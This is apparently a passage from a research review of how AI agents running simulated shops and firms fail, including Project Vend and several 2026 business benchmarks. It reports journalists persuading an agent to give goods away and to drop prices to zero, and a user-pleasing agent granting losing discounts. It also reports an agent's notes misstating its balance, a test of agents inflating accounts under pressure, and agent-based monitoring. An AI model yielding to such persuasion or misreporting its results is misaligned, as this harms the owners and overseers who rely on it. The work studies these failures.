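Andon Labs attributes this kind of behaviour to training models to please their users. The same eagerness to please led to Claudius's discounts, which cost a little on each sale, and to the happy hour, a single promotion that made the business insolvent on paper. One weakness can therefore cause either a slow loss or a sudden one, depending on what customers ask for. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often helped, and this should work against both kinds of loss.

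The report also describes a change that does seem gradual. Many models drifted into grandiose language, especially when they talked to other agents or reread their own messages. In extreme cases, the agents became so convinced of an emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

In one example, customers asked for refunds that only Andon Labs staff could make, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The agent acting as chief executive wrote pages about a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. If this is typical, the agent's language deteriorates before its output does. But Andon Labs gives only examples and says the language "seemingly grows over time", without measuring how often the escalation happens or how fast.

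Andon Labs' monitoring system is better at catching obvious failures than slow ones. Other AI agents read the shop agents' messages in short, overlapping sections and report anything clearly wrong. They can catch a wild email quickly, but they often lack the context to tell whether an ordinary-looking statement is true, so Andon Labs also has a reasoning model occasionally review longer stretches of the record.

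### Better tools and newer models

The San Francisco shop improved in its second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had software to keep track of customers. It also had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either, a requirement Anthropic lists among the changes that helped most.

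Claudius also got a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to treat customers leniently, Cash approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash's management.

The two agents sometimes chatted all night, and Anthropic staff would find long exchanges about "eternal transcendence" in the morning. One lasted nearly 13 hours. Stricter instructions eventually solved the problem. These exchanges seem to have been another lapse, in which the agents were incoherent for hours while the shop carried on.

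It's hard to say which change improved the results, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same months. Anthropic says its employees had also grown tired of haggling.

The agents did worse against new testers at *The Wall Street Journal*, whose newsroom tried setups from both phases. Futurism reports that about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. After more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded Claudius to give away everything in the machine for two hours. Another then convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, and prices soon dropped to zero. A manager checking once a day could have seen normal prices one day and zero the next, even though the persuasion took much longer.

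*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. This record can't simply count as one long run in a survival curve, because the shop's operators replaced the model and rebuilt the tools along the way. An agent that kept the same model and tools throughout might have done much worse.

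## What do later business simulations show?

By late 2026, researchers had built about ten more simulated businesses for AI agents, most of which ran for a simulated year or longer. When the published results were detailed enough to track a losing business over time, it was usually in trouble within weeks. A few agents worked well at first and then got worse. Their decline seems to have been mostly gradual, as they made fewer decisions or struck worse deals with suppliers.

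### Steadier agents at the vending machine

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 keeps the vending machine from the original test but runs for a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A model's score is the money its agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of a run at 3,000 to 6,000 steps, compared with at most 2,000 in the original.

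The unreliable deliveries matter because most breakdowns in the original test began when an agent wrongly assumed its goods had arrived. Even so, Andon Labs reports that the best models use tools steadily, so they no longer seem to go idle for long stretches as the first agents did.

But steady tool use doesn't guarantee steady output, because an agent can check its balance every morning without changing a price. In Fan and colleagues' own test of online shops, every model made more than a thousand tool calls, but half of the 18 models used the pricing tool fewer than three times a year on average.

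An average of final balances can't show when an agent lost money. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, and Epoch AI notes that even the best models earn a small fraction of that. The gap shows that the agents perform worse than a skilled person, but it doesn't show whether their performance declines over the year.

Language models also play the suppliers in both versions of the test. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) points out that such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. A good or bad month may then depend on how one conversation went. Most of the later tests use fixed rules for prices and customers, which makes it easier to trace a loss to the agent.

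### How long would a shop last with nobody running it?

A shop that closes on day 60 may have had a bad agent from the start, or a good one that broke down in week eight. One way to tell these cases apart is to calculate how long the shop would have lasted if the agent had done nothing.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated supermarket to run for 180 days. The agent starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent. It chooses suppliers, places orders, sets prices and decides which 40 products go on the shelves. The store closes after ten days in a row with negative funds. An agent that ordered nothing would use up its cash in 50 days, and its store would close around day 60.

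Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, most of them with several agent programs, and reported the longest-lasting run of each.

| Model | Days open | Final net worth | Items sold per day | Different products sold per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 758 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 913 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 663 | 26 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 | 322 | 12 |
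| Qwen3.5 | 71 | 1,183 | 502 | 26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 | 117 | 4 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 195 | 7 |

GLM-5.1 and Grok-4.3 lasted no longer than an idle store. On an average day, GLM-5.1 sold only four different products and Grok-4.3 only seven, from shelves that hold 40, so both were probably doing badly from the start. The closing dates alone don't show this, because a few good weeks followed by one ruinous order could produce the same dates.

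Qwen3.5's business closed after 71 days even though it sold as wide a range as Kimi K2.6's, so a narrow range can't explain every failure. Across all the runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6% of the items they ordered and the highest-quality supplier for only 21.5%. In this simulation, poor quality leads to returns and bad reviews, which reduce later sales.

Kimi K2.6's run is the most likely to contain a real decline. The model traded for 130 days, so it must have covered much of its rent for at least part of that time. However, a steady loss of about 225 a day would also have used up its money by then, so the end-of-run figures are not enough to tell whether its performance declined.

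The two stores that stayed open also lost money. Both ended below 30,000, and DeepSeek's lost about 110 a day on average. At that rate, its net worth would have reached zero about three months after the test ended. Both runs are therefore better described as censored, meaning the test ended before any failure could be observed, than as successes. Since these were each model's best runs, the typical store did worse.

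### Losses that begin in the second month

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) charts each run's funds over time, so readers can see when the losses began. Each agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts, assigns staff to them and pays monthly wages. About a third of the clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows to at least three times its advertised size, and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes, so it will forget a bad client unless it writes the name down.

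Of the 36 runs by 12 models, 14 ended in bankruptcy. Five models made a profit on average, and three of them (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) averaged more than $1 million. The results of the strong and weak models had diverged by about day 60. The strong models concentrated on one or two clients, whose growing trust reduced the work on later contracts by up to half. Models that spread their contracts over many clients went into what He and colleagues call a "payroll-driven decline".

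This decline can get steeper without the agent getting any worse. Each completed contract raises the pay of the employees who worked on it and makes them more productive, but their productivity is capped. An agent's profit can therefore shrink month after month if it keeps choosing the same kind of contract. The owner would see gradual degradation in the accounts, but the agent made its poor choice of clients in the first two months.

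Wages start at about $47,000 a month, assuming each salary is in the middle of its range, so an idle company would go bankrupt after roughly five months. A company run by xAI's Grok 4.20 lasted about as long. Grok accepted a contract in March, never finished or cancelled it, and went bankrupt 81 days later. It correctly wrote in its notes that it had one month of money left, but carried on as before. With six days of money left, it took a contract from a client whose work it had never completed on time.

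Claude Sonnet 4.6 made poor decisions almost from the first day, and its information got steadily more out of date. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down two sensible rules: check that the staff can meet the deadline, and take one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without checking any of them. Later it stopped updating its notes, which still showed $152,000 when the real balance had fallen to −$3,000.

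Two of Sonnet's three runs went bankrupt. Its average of $103,000 is far from the result of any single run, since it implies that the third ended with roughly $310,000.

Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, made more mistakes late in one run. It accepted a contract in August from a client it had blacklisted, and it missed nine deadlines for honest clients in the second half of the year. But it had moved up to harder contracts by then. He and colleagues would need to compare contracts of equal difficulty from early and late in the run to know whether the agent itself had got worse.

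He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to adversarial clients, but no whole number of the 14 bankrupt runs gives 47% (six would be 43% and seven would be 50%). The figure may be a share of the failed contracts instead.

### Bankrupt on day 17

The fastest failures occurred in E-Commerce Bench, where Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four online shops for a year. It bargains with suppliers, about a quarter of whom cheat. Money from sales clears nine days after shipping, and the agent then has to move it to the bank. The agent goes bankrupt if its bank balance is negative ten mornings in a row.

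Four of the models accounted for all ten bankruptcies in the 90 runs. Two of these, both by GPT-5.5, came on day 17, before any money from sales had cleared. In one of them, the agent had only ¥10 in the bank by the afternoon of 3 January. GPT-5.5's other three runs ended with an average of about ¥1.2 million, about twelve times what they started with. The difference apparently depended on whether the agent kept enough cash for the first few weeks.

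These two runs fit neither pattern well. The shops lost their money quickly, but they had never reached a normal level of output from which to fall. The danger was also greatest at the beginning. In 49 of the 90 runs, the bank balance hit its lowest point in January.

Fan and colleagues traced one slower bankruptcy day by day. The agent, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, opened four shops on 1 January and soon spent about three fifths of its money on stock.

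| Date | Total assets | Items in warehouse | Daily storage fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | ¥100,000 | 0 | ¥0 |
| 3 January | ¥65,101 | 0 | ¥0 |
| 22 January | ¥38,429 | 1,028 | ¥74 |
| 1 April | ¥19,198 | 1,637 | ¥251 |
| 1 May | ¥216 | 1,570 | ¥426 |
| 9 May | −¥4,111 | 1,528 | ¥428 |

"Total assets" here means money in the bank and money from sales, whether or not it has cleared. It excludes unsold stock, which the original Vending-Bench valued at its purchase price. Much of the early drop therefore comes from the agent spending cash on stock, which would have been harmless if the goods had sold.

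The agent's goods sold slowly, at about 11 items a day. Total assets fell by about ¥280 a day from late January to the end of March, and by about ¥630 a day in April. Storage fees, which rise the longer goods stay unsold, account for roughly half of the increase in daily losses. Half of the agent's 24 orders also went to fraudulent suppliers. The agent went bankrupt on 11 May.

Fan and colleagues conclude that two days of buying in January, followed by storage fees, are enough to explain the failure. An owner who checked weekly from 22 January would have seen about 14 readings during the decline. The loss was gradual, but its cause arose in the first days, and the record contains no evidence that the agent ever ran the shops well.

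Fan and colleagues also report drawdown, the largest fall from a peak in a run's total assets, as a share of the highest total the run reached. It averages 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 98% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Drawdown is useful for measuring how much an owner stands to lose, but it can't distinguish gradual from abrupt failures, because losing half the assets in a day and losing half over six months give the same figure. The version used in this paper also counts a large purchase of stock as a loss.

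### Agents that stop making decisions

Agents can also fail without running out of money. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they did nothing. Each agent runs an online shop for 365 days and gets a turn every 12 hours, or 60 turns in 30 days. The paper reports the lowest share of turns in which the agent used a tool during any 30-day stretch. Three people with no experience of running an online shop all acted in every turn.

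Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with a simple agent program called ReAct and a more elaborate one called Hermes. They measured the share of turns in which each agent acted during its quietest 30 days, a period of 60 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct scored 99.4%, while Kimi K2.6 scored 10.6%, or about six turns. In ten of the 16 combinations of model and program, the agent skipped more than half of these turns.

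Agents that acted less often didn't necessarily earn less. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes ended with the most money, about RMB 59,000, although it acted in only 22.2% of turns at its least active. GPT-5.6 Sol earned more with Hermes than with ReAct, even though with Hermes it acted in as few as 66.1% of turns. The shop holds no stock and the wholesaler sends each order directly to the customer, so a well-chosen set of products can keep selling for a while without attention.

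On average, all 16 combinations at least doubled their starting RMB 3,000, but the best made only 27.3% of what the three people made. Six earned less than a simple rule-based program that checked the shop every day and filled empty slots from a market report. In this simulation, an idle agent costs the owner income but doesn't ruin the business.

According to a summary on the *MerchantBench* web page, agents "may gradually stop acting". That would be gradual degradation, but the lowest 30-day share can't confirm it, because an agent that was idle in the first month and busy afterwards could get the same score. Monthly activity for each run would show whether agents stopped gradually.

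CEO-Bench, a test by Chen and colleagues, has a clearer case of an agent that got worse. The agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Customers' tastes change and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, so a company that doesn't adapt will lose business. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early on, built up a cash reserve and then became more passive. It had attracted more customers than Claude Fable 5, but partway through the simulation it had none left. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run.

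The customers could have left quickly or slowly. Each one decides separately whether to cancel, but a competitor's improvement can push many to leave at about the same time. An owner might have had some warning from tracking the number of customers, and would probably have had more from tracking the agent's activity.

An owner could have missed the problem by looking only at the final score, which is cash on hand at the end. A company with no customers can still score well if it has enough money saved. Opus 4.8 was one of only three models to finish above $1 million in its best run, along with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other models often went bankrupt before day 500, and a rule-based program beat them all.

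### Higher profits, worse bargains

The best evidence of gradual degradation comes from agents that were making money. Fan and colleagues scored every deal with an honest supplier by how far the agent lowered the price from the public reference price towards the supplier's minimum. For 16 of the 18 models, the average score was lower in the second half of a run than in the first. The largest drop was 9.6 percentage points, for GLM 5.1.

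To control for agents buying different goods or facing tougher suppliers later in the year, Fan and colleagues looked at repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, whose lowest acceptable price stayed fixed. They compared the actual sequence of prices with random reshuffles of it. An agent that learned from experience should pay less over time and do better than the reshuffles. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview clearly did. Fifteen models did clearly worse than the reshuffles, tending to pay more on later orders.

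Seventeen of the 18 models also made a larger share of their deals with fraudulent suppliers in the second half of the run. This finding is less certain because the change varied a lot between runs of the same model.

GPT-5.6 Sol declined on both measures. Its bargaining score fell by 6.3 points, and the share of its deals that went to fraudulent suppliers rose by about 15 percentage points. It was still the most profitable model, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1.43 million on average. An owner watching only profit would have missed the decline, which shows up only in measures of how well the agent did one part of its job.

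The total also grew more slowly after the first quarter of the year across all the models. This is weaker evidence of degradation, because each agent can have only four shops at a time, so growth would have to slow at some point even if the agent kept working equally well. Fan and colleagues say that the idea of a late-year collapse "holds only in part", because growth then stayed flat.

Some agents did neglect their orders at the end of the year, when 108 orders passed the shipping deadline in the last two weeks, compared with 46 in the first two. But this happened in at most 11 of the 90 runs, and these agents may have been winding the business down.

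### Rivals, crises and errors that add up

In a market with rivals, an agent's profit can fall even if its work hasn't changed. This makes results harder to interpret in the competitive version of Vending-Bench, where agents compete for the same customers. *CEO Arena* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Its main comparison has 27 markets, each lasting 500 days, in which companies run by eight models compete. In most of these markets, a rule-based program replaces one model. If an agent's cash declines only when a particular rival is present, that rival is a more likely cause than a change in the agent's own work. The results include 24 records of each agent's cash over time, with every bankruptcy marked.

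*CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, keeps the competition constant in a different way. The model under test runs one coffee roaster for 90 days, while the same background model always runs the other five firms in the supply chain. The researchers also tested whether agents inflate their accounts when under pressure to meet targets. An agent that does so could hide a decline from an owner who relies on its reports.

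Business conditions can also change even without a rival. *Business Arena* (2026) evaluates both the opportunities the market offered and the decisions that captured them. An owner needs to compare the two after a bad month, because an agent that captures the same share of fewer opportunities hasn't got worse.

The longest of these simulations is EnterpriseArena, which *Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses to test an agent as the finance chief of a small lender. A run can last 132 months and includes three economic crises. The researchers report the share of runs that survive to months 32, 59 and 112, and to the end. These are four points on a survival function, although the crises probably cause much of the change between them.

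Their main score is less helpful for telling when a lender failed. It averages monthly results up to the end of the run, so a bankrupt lender can still have a positive score. A lender that did well for 30 months and then collapsed could even outscore one that survived all 132 months with modest results.

Chen and colleagues name AccountingBench, a bookkeeping test published by Penrose AI in 2025, as one of the first tests of agents in long simulated tasks. Errors in the books carry over from month to month and accumulate. The total number of errors, like a cash balance, is cumulative, so its growth doesn't prove that the agent is getting worse. The agent would be degrading gradually if it made more new errors each month, which could happen if it relied on wrong entries from earlier months.

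### The shapes side by side

The table covers the simulations that show the most about how businesses lose money. "Averages" marks those whose results are averages over several runs.

| Test | Runs | Runs that failed early | Shape of the losses | Did the agent get worse? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, as described by Epoch AI | 5 per model | – | Not visible | Tool use stays steady in top models | Averages |
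| YC-Bench, by He and colleagues | 36 | 14 | Mostly steady loss, visible by about day 60 | Mostly poor early; one agent's notes went stale | Path of each run |
| RetailBench, by Zhang and colleagues | 7 (the best for each model) | 5 | Not visible | Two probably poor from the start; one may have declined | End figures |
| E-Commerce Bench, by Fan and colleagues | 90 | 10 | Two ruined by day 17; one slid from January to May | Those three were poor early; bargaining declined in 16 of 18 models | Path of each run |
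| MerchantBench, by Shi and colleagues | 48 | 0 | Idle stretches, but no average loss | Possibly; the timing of the idle stretches is unclear | Averages |
| CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues | 3 per model | Frequent | One agent lost all its customers partway through | Yes, in that case | Path of each run |

The two tests with exact counts and individual paths had 24 bankruptcies in total. Only a few have a published account of what the agent was doing beforehand, so the balance between bad starts and later declines could change. Zhang and colleagues have already released some of the evidence needed to classify more failures, in the complete records of their supermarket runs. These records should show whether Kimi K2.6's store lost money steadily for 130 days or did well until something went wrong.

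## What happens when experimenters lengthen a task or give an agent more to track?

Controlled experiments can show how a longer or more complicated task affects the same agent, because researchers choose how many steps the task takes and how many things the agent has to track. Most business simulations can't show this because they run for a fixed time. Success rates usually fall smoothly as tasks get longer, though in some tests they drop abruptly. Neither pattern shows how an individual run fails, and there is much less evidence about what happens within runs.

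### Longer tasks and later steps

A horizon curve plots an agent's success rate against task length, using different tasks at each length. Readers can easily mistake it for an output path because both tend to fall from left to right. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of AI assistants, warns that the horizontal axis of its chart "compares different tasks; it does not show progress within one episode".

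Two invented agents show that a horizon curve can have a different shape from the individual runs behind it. The first gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. Under the *p*ᴸ formula for tasks that need every step right, its success rate falls below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates. Its horizon curve slopes down smoothly even though each run fails suddenly, much like the average of the 100 stopping shops. The second agent starts with 100 facts in its notes, loses one at each step and needs 80 of them at the end. It passes every task of up to 20 steps and fails every longer one, so its horizon curve drops abruptly even though each run declines steadily.

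The horizon curve can't show how risk changes during a run either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same curve can come from a hazard that rises, stays constant or falls.

Lengthening a task can also make its beginning harder. Zhao gave two open reasoning models a task in which a program could check every step, then asked for twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the first steps when the task was longer. The longer version also had longer lookup lists, which seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. So an agent that fails a long task may have performed worse from the start, without declining during the run.

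### Nine models on four kinds of task

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models. Six were open models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the three commercial models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the nine date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

In three of the four kinds of task, the agent received a series of instructions. It had to keep several account balances up to date, follow one variable among distractions, or apply a sequence of edits to a short piece of text. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next one. Tasks ranged from 2 to 32 steps, but the chains stopped at 16 because the budget ran out. A program checked every result.

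Mittal then compared how well a straight line, a threshold and a geometric curve fitted the results for each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve, which is the *p*ᴸ formula again, assumes the same chance of success at every step. It fitted best in 28 combinations. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly.

Success fell fastest on the chain task. The table shows the share of runs in which six of the models reached the end.

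| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

A constant risk per step doesn't fit the first row. With constant risk, Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success on 8-link chains would fall to about 76% on 16-link chains (0.87 × 0.87), but it fell to 13%. The drop looks like a threshold, but Mittal tested no lengths between 8 and 16 links, so success could have dropped all at once or a little with each added link.

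In the last row, success rises again on longer chains, which suggests that chance also affected the results. All the chain results are multiples of one fifteenth, so each percentage probably comes from only 15 runs.

Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. In one variant of the instruction tasks, the agent saw a shortened record, and in another it received all the instructions at once. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the ordinary version, 33% with all the instructions at once, and 50% with the shortened record. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline.

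That conclusion is too broad. The shortened record left out some of the agent's own earlier work, so the missing information may explain the result. The 32 short instructions also contain far less text than a shop agent reads in a month. Still, the experiment gives operators good reason to test an agent before cutting its history to save money.

### Accuracy within a run

Mittal also scored individual steps. In long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal takes this as evidence that the hazard rises as a run goes on.

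But the average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a first error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also found that one wrong step made the next much more likely to be wrong. Step accuracy can therefore fall even if the risk of a first error never rises. Suppose that out of 100 runs of 32 steps, 40 go wrong at the first step, the other 60 have a constant 1% risk of going wrong at each step, and no run recovers. Average accuracy would be about 0.57 in the first third of the steps and 0.46 in the last third, close to what Mittal found.

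This example doesn't match all of Mittal's results, because the first error typically came about a third of the way through a run. To measure the hazard directly, researchers would need to leave out the runs that had already gone wrong.

Mittal also found failures like the one that stopped o3-mini in Vending-Bench. In 21% of runs, the agent gave a reply that the program couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer tasks.

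### An average that fits no agent

Mittal reports an average step reliability of 0.61 and uses it to project success on longer tasks, from 8 steps (typical of one well-known benchmark) to 100 (typical of commercial use). But the projections are far higher than the projection formula gives.

| Steps | 0.61 to that power | Mittal's projection | Average of an invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
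| 15 | 0.0006 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | less than 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The likely explanation is that Mittal projected success separately for each combination of model and task, then averaged the results. If the combinations differ widely in reliability, this gives a much higher figure than raising the average reliability to a power. The last column uses an invented mix in which a quarter of the combinations have a step reliability of 0.999, a quarter have 0.95 and half have 0.25. Their average is also 0.61, and the mix reproduces every projection to within 0.01. Other mixes would fit too, and Mittal's published data could show which is closest.

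If this explanation is right, the projection does not describe any particular agent. In the invented mix, the best quarter would still complete about 90% of 100-step tasks, and the rest would complete almost none. The average falls slowly after 8 steps because the weakest half has failed by then. An operator would need to measure per-step reliability for their own agent and task, since 0.999 and 0.95 look similar on a short test.

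### Newer models on chains of requests

Newer models did better than the geometric curve predicts in a test of jobs that involve sending requests to web services. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains. They would have passed only 41% of those chains if each subtask had failed independently at its usual rate.

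Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can skip some of the chain. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls. The 74% also leaves out two of the eleven 20-subtask chains, which no model passed. Including them lowers the figure to 61%.

Wan and colleagues suggest that success is also correlated across steps within a run, because a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the rest. If so, the independent-steps formula would underestimate success even under stricter grading.

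In 77% of failed runs on the nine remaining chains, the agent did all the required work but then submitted a final answer with an error, such as a wrong value or a missing field. An operator tracking completed work would have seen nothing wrong until that last step. But nearly all of these failures came from two chains, so they may reflect those particular tasks more than long tasks in general.

### Partial credit for unfinished work

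In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran a larger experiment with ten open models. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths. Each model tried each task three times with each of two agent programs, which produced 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler program, the success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take at least two hours.

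They also used a partial-credit measure, the Graceful Degradation Score, to distinguish near misses from complete failures. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and a run's score is the total weight of the subtasks the agent completed correctly. In one task, the agent has to fix a slow database query. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, the fix 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and fixes the query but damages the data and fails the tests would score 0.60.

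Average scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 at the shortest length to 0.44 at the longest, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason for the difference is that the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably predict how many steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25.

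The score is calculated at the end of a run, so it shows how much a failed run achieved but not when it went wrong. On the longest tasks, the average score was 0.59, and 53% of runs earned the full 1. The other 47% must have averaged about 0.13, so most failed runs were far from finished.

GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign that one error leads to others, but the longer tasks might also have had harder first subtasks. Either way, few agents can have done most of a long job well and then faltered near the end.

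Khanal and colleagues also say that success fell faster than a constant risk per step would predict. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 76% of short tasks. With a constant risk per step, it would have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts on tasks of that length. DeepSeek V3, for instance, completed 85% rather than the predicted 74%. Results on medium-length tasks were mixed.

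The second agent program let models save notes to a scratchpad. The scratchpad never improved the average score on the two longer groups of tasks, and it lowered the score for six of the ten models. But no run could exceed 70 steps, so these agents needed notes much less than an agent that runs a shop for months.

### A meltdown detector that misses loops

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect meltdowns automatically. Their Meltdown Onset Point is the first step at which an agent's choice of tools becomes unusually varied. The detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates their entropy, a measure of variety:

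H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that used tool *i*. It reports a meltdown if the entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier.

| Last five tool calls | Entropy | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 bits | No |
| Two tools, used 3 and 2 times | 0.97 bits | No |
| Three tools, used 2, 2 and 1 times | 1.52 bits | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 bits | Yes |
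| Five different tools | 2.32 bits | Yes |

The detector can therefore trigger only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls, and an agent that keeps repeating the same call scores zero. A competent programmer could easily use four tools in five calls by listing the files in a folder, reading one, editing it, running the tests and reading the file again.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same inputs and the same result, which is the behaviour this detector misses. Khanal and colleagues' formula counts only which tools the agent used, so calling one tool repeatedly with slightly different inputs can't push the entropy over the limit, although they write that it can.

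Two other rules kept common failures out of the results. The program stopped a run if the agent made the same call three times within six steps, or if it kept replying without using a tool after three reminders. Many of the Vending-Bench breakdowns would have triggered one of these rules and not counted as meltdowns.

On the longest tasks, the detector reported meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, compared with at most 4% for any other model. Yet their partial-credit scores, 0.87 and 0.89, were among the highest. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious plans, which sometimes become unmanageable. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range of tools even when a run is going well.

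Khanal and colleagues set the limit using 1,590 runs on short tasks. They left checking it against hand-labelled meltdowns for later, and the table for the detector's accuracy in their paper is blank. Until someone does that check, the 19% and 13% are best treated as measures of how often the agents varied their tools. A quick first test would be whether the flagged runs scored worse than other runs of the same task.

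### A cliff in the number of things to track

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) kept the number of steps fixed and gave the agent more to track. In their simulated puzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers to reach a series of goals. Song and Cai varied the number of rooms, containers and objects (the state size) and the number of conditions that each goal depends on. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 had 40 steps per puzzle and tried 100 puzzles at each setting.

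| State size | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 4 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A finer scan with one condition per goal found success rates of 78% at size 13, 52% at size 14 and 1% at size 15. Small risks adding up over a longer task can't explain such a steep drop. If larger puzzles needed proportionally more steps, each equally risky, the success rate would have fallen only from 78% at size 13 to about 75% at size 15.

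Song and Cai compare the abrupt drop in success to water reaching its boiling point, but the drop may not be typical. They tried three simulated environments in small pilot tests and chose this one because success fell clearly and steadily as they added conditions, which didn't happen in the other two.

The drop was also gentler for GPT-4o mini. With one condition per goal, it solved 99% of puzzles at size 5, 92% at size 10 and 46% at size 20. Haiku 4.5 solved none at size 20, although it is a newer and generally stronger model. Haiku's abrupt collapse may therefore have more to do with how it works with this agent program than with how much it can track. Song and Cai acknowledge that the program may be partly responsible.

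They also tested whether extra steps would help on puzzles of size 10 with six conditions. The success rate was zero with 20 steps, 12% with 40 and 32% with 80. Some agents may have been running out of steps, but the rise to 32% could be chance, because the unchanged 40-step setting produced success rates from 8% to 40% in the other side experiments.

### When the record goes wrong

The cliff is a drop in success rate between puzzle sizes, each tested in a separate set of runs. To see what happened within a run, Song and Cai compared the agent's written record of the puzzle with the puzzle's true state. At each step, one model call chose an action and another updated the record. Song and Cai counted the record as lost when its average accuracy over five steps fell below one half, and compared when this happened with when the agent made its first invalid action.

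In most of the runs where the agent both lost the record and took an invalid action, it lost the record first, by a median of two steps. The invalid action never came first. The agent seems to have chosen actions that fit its record but were impossible in the actual puzzle. A shop agent would make the same mistake if it told a worker to load the machine with 40 cans that were still in its notes but had already been sold.

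The two-step lead doesn't show whether the record failed gradually or all at once. If the record went from perfect to useless in a single step, its five-step average would drop to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4, and the record would count as lost at the third bad step. A record that had been getting worse for 20 steps could count as lost at the same step. A chart of the record's accuracy at every step would show which happened.

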